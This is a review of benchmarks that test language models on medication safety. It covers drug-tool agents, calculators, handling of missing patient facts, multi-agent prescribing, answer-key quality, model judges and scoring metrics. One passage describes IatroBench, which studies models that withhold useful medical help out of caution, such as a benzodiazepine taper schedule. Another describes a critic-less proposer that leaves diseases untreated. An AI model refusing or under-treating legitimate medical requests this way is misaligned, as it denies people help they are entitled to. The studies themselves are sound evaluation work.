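Other teams tested TxAgent in CURE-Bench, a 2025 competition on treatment questions. It scored 69.3% on the final test set, according to Xie and Zhang (2025), in *CureAgent*, who also ran several Gemini models:

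| Model | Without search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.1% | 69.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.8% | 74.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 71.0% | 81.3% |

With ordinary web search, Gemini 2.5 Flash did as well as TxAgent, and the two larger models did better. The newest model gained the most from searching but still got almost one question in five wrong. Gemini searched the open web, not a drug database, so these results do not show how well it would do with TxAgent's tools.

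Giving a model more tools can also increase its errors. When Xie and Zhang expanded TxAgent's set from about 200 tools to more than 600, its accuracy on practice questions fell from 92.0% to 87.5%.

### When the model has the facts but doesn't use them

Two teams in the competition examined why TxAgent failed and emphasised different causes. Cofala, Schrader and colleagues (2025), in *MedAI*, attributed many errors to TxAgent's search. It repeated tool calls because it had misnamed an input, or chose the wrong tool when a better one was available. Adding DailyMed, a source of complete US drug labels, improved its accuracy.

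Xie and Zhang put more emphasis on how TxAgent used the evidence it retrieved. They sorted 73 of its wrong answers and attributed 65.8% to retrieval or reasoning. They found that in the vast majority of those, TxAgent had gathered enough evidence but still drew the wrong conclusion. Most of the other errors were in the format of the answer.

An experiment by Cofala and colleagues supports the second explanation. They gave several models the same text that TxAgent had retrieved. OpenAI's open gpt-oss models did better than TxAgent with this text, and the original Llama model, which was trained further to make TxAgent, did worse. These differences come from how the models used the text, so better retrieval would not remove them.

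Xie and Zhang split the work between two models. TxAgent searched, and Gemini 2.5 Flash read the results and answered. One copy of each scored 74.7%, more than either did alone. When they ran TxAgent thirty times, gave the results to three copies of Gemini and let Gemini search the web too, the score rose to 83.8%. But accuracy fell when the model had to reason over more than about 12,000 tokens (words or word fragments) of material, and patients with long drug lists and many diseases generate the most material.

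In MedPIC-Bench, too, most wrong answers to the deactivation questions mentioned the patient fact that should have decided the answer. Retrieving the drug label could supply a missing kidney-function limit, but the model would still have to compare that limit with the right patient value.

Remedies for this failure have had mixed results. Repeating the allergy list at the end of the prompt prevented most of the cases in which a model chose a drug the patient was allergic to. Medical training raised Gemma's scores on patient-specific rules but did not close the gap between applying and withdrawing them. More reasoning effort did not clearly improve the NHS medication reviews.

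### Leaving the calculation to a program

Arithmetic is easier to take away from the model. Ocampo Osorio, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models*, had models write a short Python program for each case, which a computer then ran. They used 1,100 cases from the corrected release of MedCalc-Bench and two sizes of the open model Qwen2.5:

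| What the model received | What did the calculation | Qwen 7B | Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note, formula and correct values | Model | 72.0% | 83.5% |
| Note, formula and correct values | Program | 75.3% | 90.5% |
| Note only | Program | 28.0% | 44.7% |

The program helped the larger model by about seven percentage points. The gain for the smaller one could have been due to chance, and Mistral-7B did worse when it wrote programs than when it did the calculations itself. Some of the remaining errors came from programs that converted units unnecessarily.

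Removing the formula and the values lowered both models' scores by more than 45 points. A program that uses an outdated creatinine value still returns the wrong creatinine clearance (CrCl).

The researchers also wrote 22 of the benchmark's 55 calculators by hand. Given the correct values, these calculators were right in all 440 cases they covered, and they returned no answer in the others. When Qwen 32B had to extract the values from the note, the handwritten calculators got 97.5% of the 440 cases right. Programs that the model wrote from the note alone got 57.6%. A calculator that specifies which values it needs therefore seems to help the model find them, as well as supplying the formula. The 22 calculators covered only laboratory, physical and date calculations, whose values may be easier to extract than those for scores with many criteria.

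Ocampo Osorio and colleagues recommend using a verified calculator where one exists and a generated program where none does. This combination gave the larger model its best score, 91.1%. Cockcroft-Gault is a fixed formula in constant use, so a hospital has little reason to let a model write a new program for it for every patient.

### Treating missing facts as unknown

A calculator also has to handle values missing from the record. Some systems treat these as normal. If a patient's creatinine has not been measured, such a system could recommend a full dose as if the kidneys were healthy.

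Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Unknown is not normal*, tested a system that keeps the two apart. It works in four steps:

1. A language model marks each needed fact as present, absent or unknown, and quotes the text that supports it.
2. Ordinary code rejects any claim whose quotation is not in the note, and converts the units.
3. The code works out the range of results that are still possible given the unknown facts.
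4. If the range crosses a decision limit, the code asks the clinician for a fact that could settle the matter. Otherwise it asks nothing.

Suppose that the 79-year-old woman's weight is missing. With her creatinine of 1.6, the Cockcroft-Gault formula reduces to

CrCl = (140 − 79) × weight / (72 × 1.6) × 0.85 ≈ 0.45 × weight

If she could weigh anything from 40 to 100 kg, her CrCl could be between 18 and 45. That range includes the limit of 30, so the system would have to ask for her weight. With a creatinine of 3.0, the range would be about 10 to 24. All of that is below 30, so the system would not need her weight to apply a rule with that single limit.

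The study used 1,200 invented emergency patients and six calculators, including Cockcroft-Gault. Claude Haiku 4.5 read the notes in every approach below except the last. The table shows the results when a simulated clinician correctly answered every question it could. A risk category that is too low is the dangerous kind of error.

| Approach | Right category | Questions per patient | Category too low |
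|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about every missing fact | 99.4% | 1.78 | 0.1% |
| Ask only if the answer could matter | 99.4% | 0.92 | 0.1% |
| Treat missing facts as normal | 91.2% | 0.21 | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 makes all the decisions | 99.6% | 0.99 | 0.1% |

Claude Opus 5.5 had no fixed rules about what to ask but was as accurate as the code, although 9.5% of its questions could not have changed the result. When the simulated clinician sometimes gave a wrong answer or did not know, the code got 87.0% of patients right, compared with 83.5% for Claude Opus 5.5. The model then answered too early for 2.7% of patients, which the code never did.

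Treating missing facts as normal was slightly more accurate under those conditions, at 88.0%, because it seldom depended on the clinician. But it still put 8.4% of patients in too low a category, compared with 0.3% for the code, so anyone choosing by accuracy alone would have picked the more dangerous method.

These invented notes were tidier than real ones and were written by a Claude model, which may have made them easier for Claude Haiku to read. Vera Zúñiga also ran the reading step on 584 published case reports from MedCalc-Bench. Only 52% contained enough information to determine the category. The study could not test whether asking questions helped with those reports, because there was no one to answer them.

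The approach also doesn't settle some medical choices, such as which body weight to use in the Cockcroft-Gault equation. Code applies whichever convention its programmer chose. It reproduced only 51% of the benchmark's Cockcroft-Gault answers from the benchmark's own values, because the benchmark switches between actual, ideal and adjusted weight.

ATLAS, the guideline-based planner, also treats unreported facts as unknown, yet it got fewer than a quarter of its plans fully right when facts were hidden. A treatment plan needs many more decisions than a risk score, and code can only find the relevant questions if someone has written down the rules that connect them.

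### Several models in discussion

Hospitals sometimes bring specialists together to discuss a patient with several diseases. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons Learned from Evaluation of LLM based Multi-agents in Safer Therapy Recommendation*, had language models imitate such a meeting. One copy of the model played a general practitioner, who set the treatment goals, looked for conflicts between drugs and diseases, and called in other copies as specialists. They debated for up to five rounds.

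The researchers compared this team with a single model that followed the same steps without specialists and a single model that only wrote a plan. They ran four models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, on four written cases.

The single model that worked in steps did about as well as the team of specialists. In one case, a 67-year-old woman on long-term warfarin had a urinary infection, and her doctor had prescribed trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which interacts with warfarin. The models that wrote a plan without working in steps kept the antibiotic and did not specify a change in the warfarin dose. Both the teams and the stepwise single models switched her to nitrofurantoin, which the researchers accepted, so in this case the improvement came from the steps and not the specialists. The same switch could be wrong for the 79-year-old woman because of her kidneys.

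The team did help in a case about stopping clot-preventing drugs before surgery, where only the team built on Mistral's model proposed the temporary replacement drug in the answer key. But discussion introduced some inaccurate details, and an earlier design that consulted every specialist at the start added unnecessary drugs. Most errors were omissions, whichever method the models used. Four cases are too few to rule out a benefit from teams, and all four models are now old.

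#### A proposer and a critic

Jiang and colleagues used hospital records to test a system in which two copies of a model, a proposer and a critic, exchange responses for up to five rounds. A search supplies both with short summaries of drug data, and fixed rules then remove drugs that interact too strongly or are contraindicated.

The researchers removed one part at a time to see what each contributed. Overlap is the share of drugs that appear on both the system's list and the hospital's.

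| Version | Overlap | Interaction rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.31 | 1.7% |
| Without the critic | 0.19 | 0% |
| Without the search | 0.26 | 1.3% |
| Without the final rules | 0.30 | 1.8% |

Without the critic, the proposer wrote short drug lists that had no drug interactions but left diseases untreated. Removing the search did not raise the interaction rate either.

The drug summaries were essential, however, for the 71-year-old man with heart failure and kidney disease. With them, the critic objected to metformin and ketorolac because of his kidneys, and later recommended replacing warfarin with apixaban. When the researchers removed the summaries, the critic did neither. This is one case, but it suggests that a second copy of a model may miss a danger unless something in the prompt points to it. The interaction rate counts only conflicts between drugs, so it would not have shown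 the loss of the kidney warnings.

The critic also depends on the quality of the summaries. The metformin summary listed an eGFR below 45 as a contraindication, and the critic labelled the drug "contraindicated" at the man's eGFR of 38. Jiang and colleagues themselves put that limit at 30 and warn only against starting the drug at his level, but he was already taking it. Withholding it was still reasonable while his heart failure was unstable, but the same error could deprive a stable patient of a useful drug.

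At the end, the critic reported no further safety concerns. The final list still combined lisinopril, an ACE inhibitor, with spironolactone. The combination is standard treatment for heart failure, but a man with weak kidneys needs potassium tests while taking it, and the published exchange does not mention any.

Jiang and colleagues also checked the lists against criteria that the system's rules did not use. Compared with RETAIN, an older neural network, the system triggered 61% fewer Beers warnings and included 34% more of the treatments that START recommends. It prescribed about a fifth fewer drugs, which probably explains only part of the drop in warnings. Together, these results are better evidence than the interaction rate, because prescribing too little would have lowered the START result. But RETAIN is a weak baseline, and the comparison does not show whether the system prescribes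 better than a doctor.

*PRISMATIC* (2026) describes another group of cooperating models, one of which checks each prescription for interactions. It reports that 99.2% of the system's prescriptions contained no interactions, while even the strongest specialised models had difficulty exceeding 95%. It also reports that the system stayed more accurate than the models it was compared with as patients' diseases and drugs increased. The accuracy result matters more for multimorbidity, because a system can avoid interactions by leaving out treatment, as the cautious proposer in the previous study did.

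## How far can the benchmark scores be trusted?

Benchmark scores can show which of two models does better on the same questions and what kinds of mistakes each makes. They are much weaker evidence of how often a model would harm a real patient. How researchers write the questions, choose the right answers and grade the replies can change a score for reasons that have little to do with prescribing.

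### Where the right answers come from

Most test-writers take their answers from guideline rules, from doctors' past prescriptions or from the judgment of experts.

Guideline rules are the easiest to check because anyone can look up the limit. But a model scores points for following the rule even where a good doctor would depart from it. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that MedPIC-Bench's cases leave out uncertainty, patients' preferences, local guidance and clinicians' judgment. They also discarded ambiguous questions, which makes the scoring fairer but may make the test easier.

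*MedSafe-Dx* gives some idea of how much leaving out unclear cases can affect a benchmark's results. It tests whether models recognise patients who need urgent attention, and involves no prescribing. Its developer, the clinical software company Cortico, set aside cases whose right answer was unclear. In an audit, reviewers judged the models' answers unsafe in 27.0% of the cases set aside and 14.8% of those kept (*MedSafe-Dx v0.3*, 2026). A medication test that excludes unclear cases probably leaves out many patients with several diseases, because their treatment most often depends on judgment.

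Past prescriptions include the compromises that doctors make for patients with several diseases, but also the doctors' mistakes. A model scored against them earns the point for repeating a mistake and loses it for correcting the mistake. Chase and colleagues call finding the true answer "a perennial challenge" because medication errors are so common. The answers in RxEval and in the study of GLM-5's drug lists come from MIMIC-IV, which covers a single hospital in Boston, so a model also scores higher by matching that hospital's habits.

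Experts can adapt an answer to the patient, but they agree less when a case requires more judgment. Kousar and colleagues report that two annotators independently gave the same label to 222 of the 230 questions in DoseBench. Those questions cover two common painkillers, and the patient is a healthy adult unless otherwise stated. In a study mentioned earlier, pharmacists reviewed whole cases, and their agreement on specific problems was only fair.

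Answer keys can also be wrong, as the audits of MedCalc-Bench found. In the MedSafe-Dx audit, reviewers disagreed with the original labels in 37 of 142 cases, mainly because each disease had one fixed severity. Anaemia, for example, counted as harmless even in a patient who was taking a blood thinner and had black stools, a sign of bleeding. Only 57% of the heaviest penalties had gone to answers that the reviewers also considered unsafe. The reviewers were AI models, with people settling disagreements between them, so the audit is not definitive either.

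A model's consistency and confidence can't replace a good answer key for checking whether its answers are right. In DoseBench, GPT-5.6 Terra gave its most common answer in 93.6% of repeated runs, the highest rate of the eight models, but only 54.8% of its final answers were right. It rated its confidence at 9.2 out of 10 on average when it was right and 8.6 when it was wrong.

### What multiple choice adds and removes

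Multiple-choice questions are easy to grade, but they usually list the right answer, which a model may recognise without working out why it is right. In a study described in PsyPost's *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions*, researchers changed exam questions so that "none of the other answers" became the right choice. All six models became less accurate. Accuracy fell least for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, by about 9 to 16 percentage points.

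The same effect may explain some, though not all, of the wrong answers to MedPIC-Bench's deactivation questions.

Models also tend to do better when they can compare options than when they judge a single item, as Blotske and colleagues note about their interaction tests. A prescriber often has only one item to judge, such as a proposed drug for a patient.

Multiple-choice questions also prevent some errors. A model that only picks letters cannot make a tenfold unit error, like the one in the meropenem answer, or forget a blood test that isn't among the options. Open-ended reviews, like those in *Frontier Large Language Models for Comprehensive Medication Review in CKD Patients*, allow these errors.

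### Models that write the questions

Zhao and colleagues attribute the shortage of real medication-safety data to privacy rules and limited access. Many researchers therefore use a language model to write the cases. The model's drafts may contain its own errors, and their wording may make the questions easier for related models. Questions can also become harder when a model writes wrong options meant to mislead other models, as in RxEval. Nobody can tell which effect is larger without a second set of questions written by people.

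Researchers can also lower scores by keeping only the questions that models fail. *IatroBench* (2026) tests whether models withhold useful medical help out of caution, for instance when a layperson asks for a schedule to come off a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative. It has 60 scenarios, ten of them about managing medicines. Apart from the control cases, the researchers kept only scenarios that had triggered this caution in at least four models during pilot tests. Such a set is useful for studying the failure, but a high failure rate on it is weak evidence of how often the problem occurs in ordinary use. The same applies to MedMistake-Bench and RxQA, whose creators also selected questions that particular models had failed.

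### Models that grade the answers

Having doctors grade thousands of free-text answers is too expensive, so researchers often use another model as the judge. Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, warn that the scores can vary with the choice of judge. In the earlier test of cut-off messages, the model judges were more lenient than the clinicians.

In *Beyond Correctness* (August 2026), de Oliveira, Gwinnutt and colleagues proposed a way to test judges without collecting new human ratings. They took existing medical questions with known answers and used ordinary code to damage the answers by a measured amount, for example by changing the input numbers in a clinical calculation. This gave them pairs in which one answer was known to be better. A judge saw each pair three times and had to pick the better answer, so guessing would score 50%.

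The researchers trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, as a judge and tested it on about 3,000 pairs. They trained the best version first on judgments written by Claude Opus 4.6, then with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct choices. It chose correctly in 81% of pairs on average. Reinforcement learning alone made the model worse than it was before training.

The trained judge was much less accurate when the two answers were close in quality. On calculations and on extracting details from clinical trials, it was right in 90% of the easiest pairs but only 69% of the hardest. This makes it less reliable for ranking the leading models, whose answers are often close in quality. Larger models, including Claude Opus 4.6 itself, were better judges on average, though the small trained judge matched or beat them on some tasks.

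The judges' verdicts also varied between attempts. In about 8% of pairs, the untrained judge model was right at least once in three attempts but not every time. Training reduced this to 5%. A judge can also reply without a usable verdict, and an automatic pipeline might count that as a wrong answer by the model under test. De Oliveira and colleagues therefore report unusable replies separately from wrong verdicts.

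These percentages do not apply directly to the medication studies. Most judges in those studies compare one answer with a key instead of choosing between two answers. The researchers also damaged answers only by making them incorrect, and they leave tests with dangerous content to future work.

Omissions may be especially hard for an LLM judge to catch. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) cites a paper by Karotsieris on AI-written clinical notes whose title begins "LLM judges verify presence, not absence". If the same is true of treatment plans, a judge will miss a forgotten potassium test unless the answer key lists it.

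### PsiBench and the hospital standard

Each year, more than 2,000 US hospitals use a set of test orders to check whether their prescribing software warns doctors about dangerous orders. In *A Three-Tier Operational Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026), Proulx, Daines and colleagues gave language models a similar test, called PsiBench. The experts who wrote its 492 scenarios also helped develop the hospital test.

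The preprint describes three tiers:

| Tier | Scenarios | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 50 potentially fatal orders and 48 safe decoys | Whether a model can separate the most dangerous orders from harmless ones |
| Operational | 261 other unsafe orders and 133 safe ones | Performance on the alerts that hospital software handles routinely |
| Attribution | 311 orders that need an alert | Whether the alert names the right kind of danger |

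The safe orders in the operational tier include 41 for which a warning would be excessive, so the test is stricter about alert fatigue than one that rewards every technically true warning. The preprint describes the tiers as non-overlapping, but the first two account for all 492 scenarios. The 311 orders in the third must therefore be the same 50 fatal and 261 other unsafe orders, scored differently.

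The researchers ran each of 40 models from ten companies three times on every scenario between 21 and 23 April 2026. Sensitivity ranged from 81.4% to 100% and specificity from 6.1% to 81.8%. OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest F1, 92.3%, just ahead of o3 at 92.2%. The preprint gives only these overall results and leaves the analysis of each tier to a separate paper.

The lowest F1 was 78.5%, which sounds respectable. But 311 of the 492 orders are unsafe, so a program that warned about every order would have a precision of 63.2% and a recall of 100%:

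2 × 0.632 × 1 / (0.632 + 1) ≈ 0.775

Three of the 40 models caught every unsafe order but had a specificity below 25%. The lowest F1, accuracy and specificity are all consistent with a single model that flagged every unsafe order and about 170 of the 181 safe ones. The weakest model scored only one point higher than a system that flags every order would.

The high share of unsafe orders in PsiBench also makes the best models' warnings look more reliable than they would be where unsafe orders are rarer. If o4-mini had the test's highest accuracy, 89.8%, it missed about 10 unsafe orders and wrongly flagged about 40 safe ones, so 88% of its warnings were correct. In a hospital where 5% of orders were unsafe, the same error rates would produce about 48 correct warnings and 210 false ones per 1,000 orders, so fewer than one warning in five would be correct.

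The hospital test is probably the one run by the Leapfrog Group, a US organisation that surveys hospitals on safety. According to Leapfrog documents, the test's developers revised its medication scenarios after the 2025 survey to reflect changes in clinical guidelines. Research benchmarks need the same updates, because a model that has learned a new guideline will lose points if the answer key follows the old one.

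Rx-LLM is a suite of medication tasks that Xingmeng Zhao, Kaitlin Blotske and colleagues released in December 2025. Kousar and colleagues list contraindications, interactions and kidney dosing among the subjects that Rx-LLM and RxSafeBench cover. RxSafeBench scores only contraindications and interactions, so the kidney-dosing tasks must belong to Rx-LLM. Separate results for kidney dosing are useful because a model can be good at spotting interactions and still give too high a dose, which a single average would hide.

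### Why different scores rank models differently

Suppose two models each make five decisions for each of ten patients. Model A makes ten mistakes, all in the same two patients. Model B makes five mistakes, each in a different patient.

| Model | Decisions right | Patients with every decision right |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% |
| B | 90% | 50% |

B scores higher on average accuracy, but A scores higher on exact match. The ranking also depends on the metric in RxEval, where GPT-5 is first on exact match and Gemini 3.1 Pro is first on F1.

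Neither score accounts for how serious a mistake is. Some benchmarks add weights for this, but the weights can decide the ranking. In MedSafe-Dx, missing a serious case costs seven points. Sending a routine patient for urgent care costs one, and so does recognising a serious case but naming the wrong danger. With the rates of each error in per cent, the total penalties for two models are:

GPT-5.2: 7 × 2.0 + 40.4 + 13.6 = 68.0

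Kimi K3: 7 × 5.0 + 26.1 + 10.9 = 72.0

GPT-5.2 ranks ahead of Kimi K3. If the penalty for a missed case were five points instead of seven, the totals would be 64.0 and 62.0, and Kimi K3 would lead. Cortico took the penalty ratio from research on how many errors of each kind triage services tolerate, and says the ratio does not measure actual harm. The difference between the two models' scores is also small enough that it could be due to chance.

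### The shortage of real patients

The earlier figure that 5% of studies used real patient data comes from a *JAMA* review that Stanford HAI's *Holistic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Medical Applications* also cites. *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging and clinical decision support* describes a systematic review which found that the vast majority of evaluations measured accuracy or performance on exam-type tasks, and few examined the process of caring for patients.

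Models tend to do worse on real clinical text than on exams. *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (Medical Economics, 2026) reports on BRIDGE, a benchmark from the US hospital group Mass General Brigham that uses health records, case reports and consultations. Top models can score about 92 on medical exams, but the best score on BRIDGE was 44.8%. BRIDGE's tasks also differ from those in the exams, so the use of real clinical text may not explain the whole gap. Ren and colleagues also found a pronounced gap between exam scores and accuracy on decisions drawn from hospital data.

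Privacy rules also limit which models researchers can test, as they did in the NHS study. RxEval tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on hospital records, but most of the other results for leading models come from invented patients. MedGuardBench's trained models raised false alarms on real records, which shows how poorly results from invented patients can carry over to real ones.

### Newer models than the ones tested

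Studies take months to publish, and companies release new models in the meantime, so benchmark scores are often for older models. The models in RxBench came out between November 2024 and May 2025, and the results appeared in December 2025. *Medmarks*, a suite of 30 medical benchmarks, covers 61 models, with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 at the top. The newest models in most of the harder medication tests are GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, while people now use GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4.

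Earlier upgrades brought large but uneven gains. On RxEval, GPT-5 scored far higher than GPT-4o, but GPT-5.4 scored no higher than GPT-5. On MedPIC-Bench, GPT-5.2 scored lower than GPT-5. The two best models on PsiBench, o4-mini and o3, were a year old when the researchers tested them, and the other 38 models almost certainly included newer ones.

MedSafe-Dx, which includes several models from autumn 2026 all tested on the same 900 invented patients, shows where some of the latest gains have come from. A perfect score is 100, and a program that sent every patient for urgent care with the same warning would score 0.

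| Model | Score | Serious cases missed | Routine cases sent for urgent care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 73.5 | 1.9% | 27.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 71.1 | 2.2% | 26.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.8 | 2.2% | 27.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.5 | 2.5% | 27.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.9 | 2.0% | 40.4% |

The newest models raised far fewer false alarms than GPT-5.2 but missed about as many serious cases. GPT-5.2 missed so few that the newer models had little room to improve. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the models in the older medication tests, scored close enough to Claude Opus 5.5 that the difference could be due to chance.

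If medication checks follow the same pattern, newer models will give fewer of the needless warnings that were the main weakness in MedPIC-Bench. But a triage test cannot show whether they choose the right dose for patients with weak kidneys or call for the blood tests that a drug requires. Current models can probably recall more drug facts and calculate better than the ones in the published tests. Their error rate on long, incomplete records is much harder to predict, because researchers have few results on such records even for older models.

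A model's settings can affect its score as much as the choice of model. DoseBench tested GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra with reasoning switched off, so they might do better in ordinary use. Rerunning the old questions on current models would measure progress directly, but public questions can end up in training data. Most of the DoseBench questions came from Reddit posts written between 2013 and 2025, so a newer model may have been trained on some of those posts and their replies.
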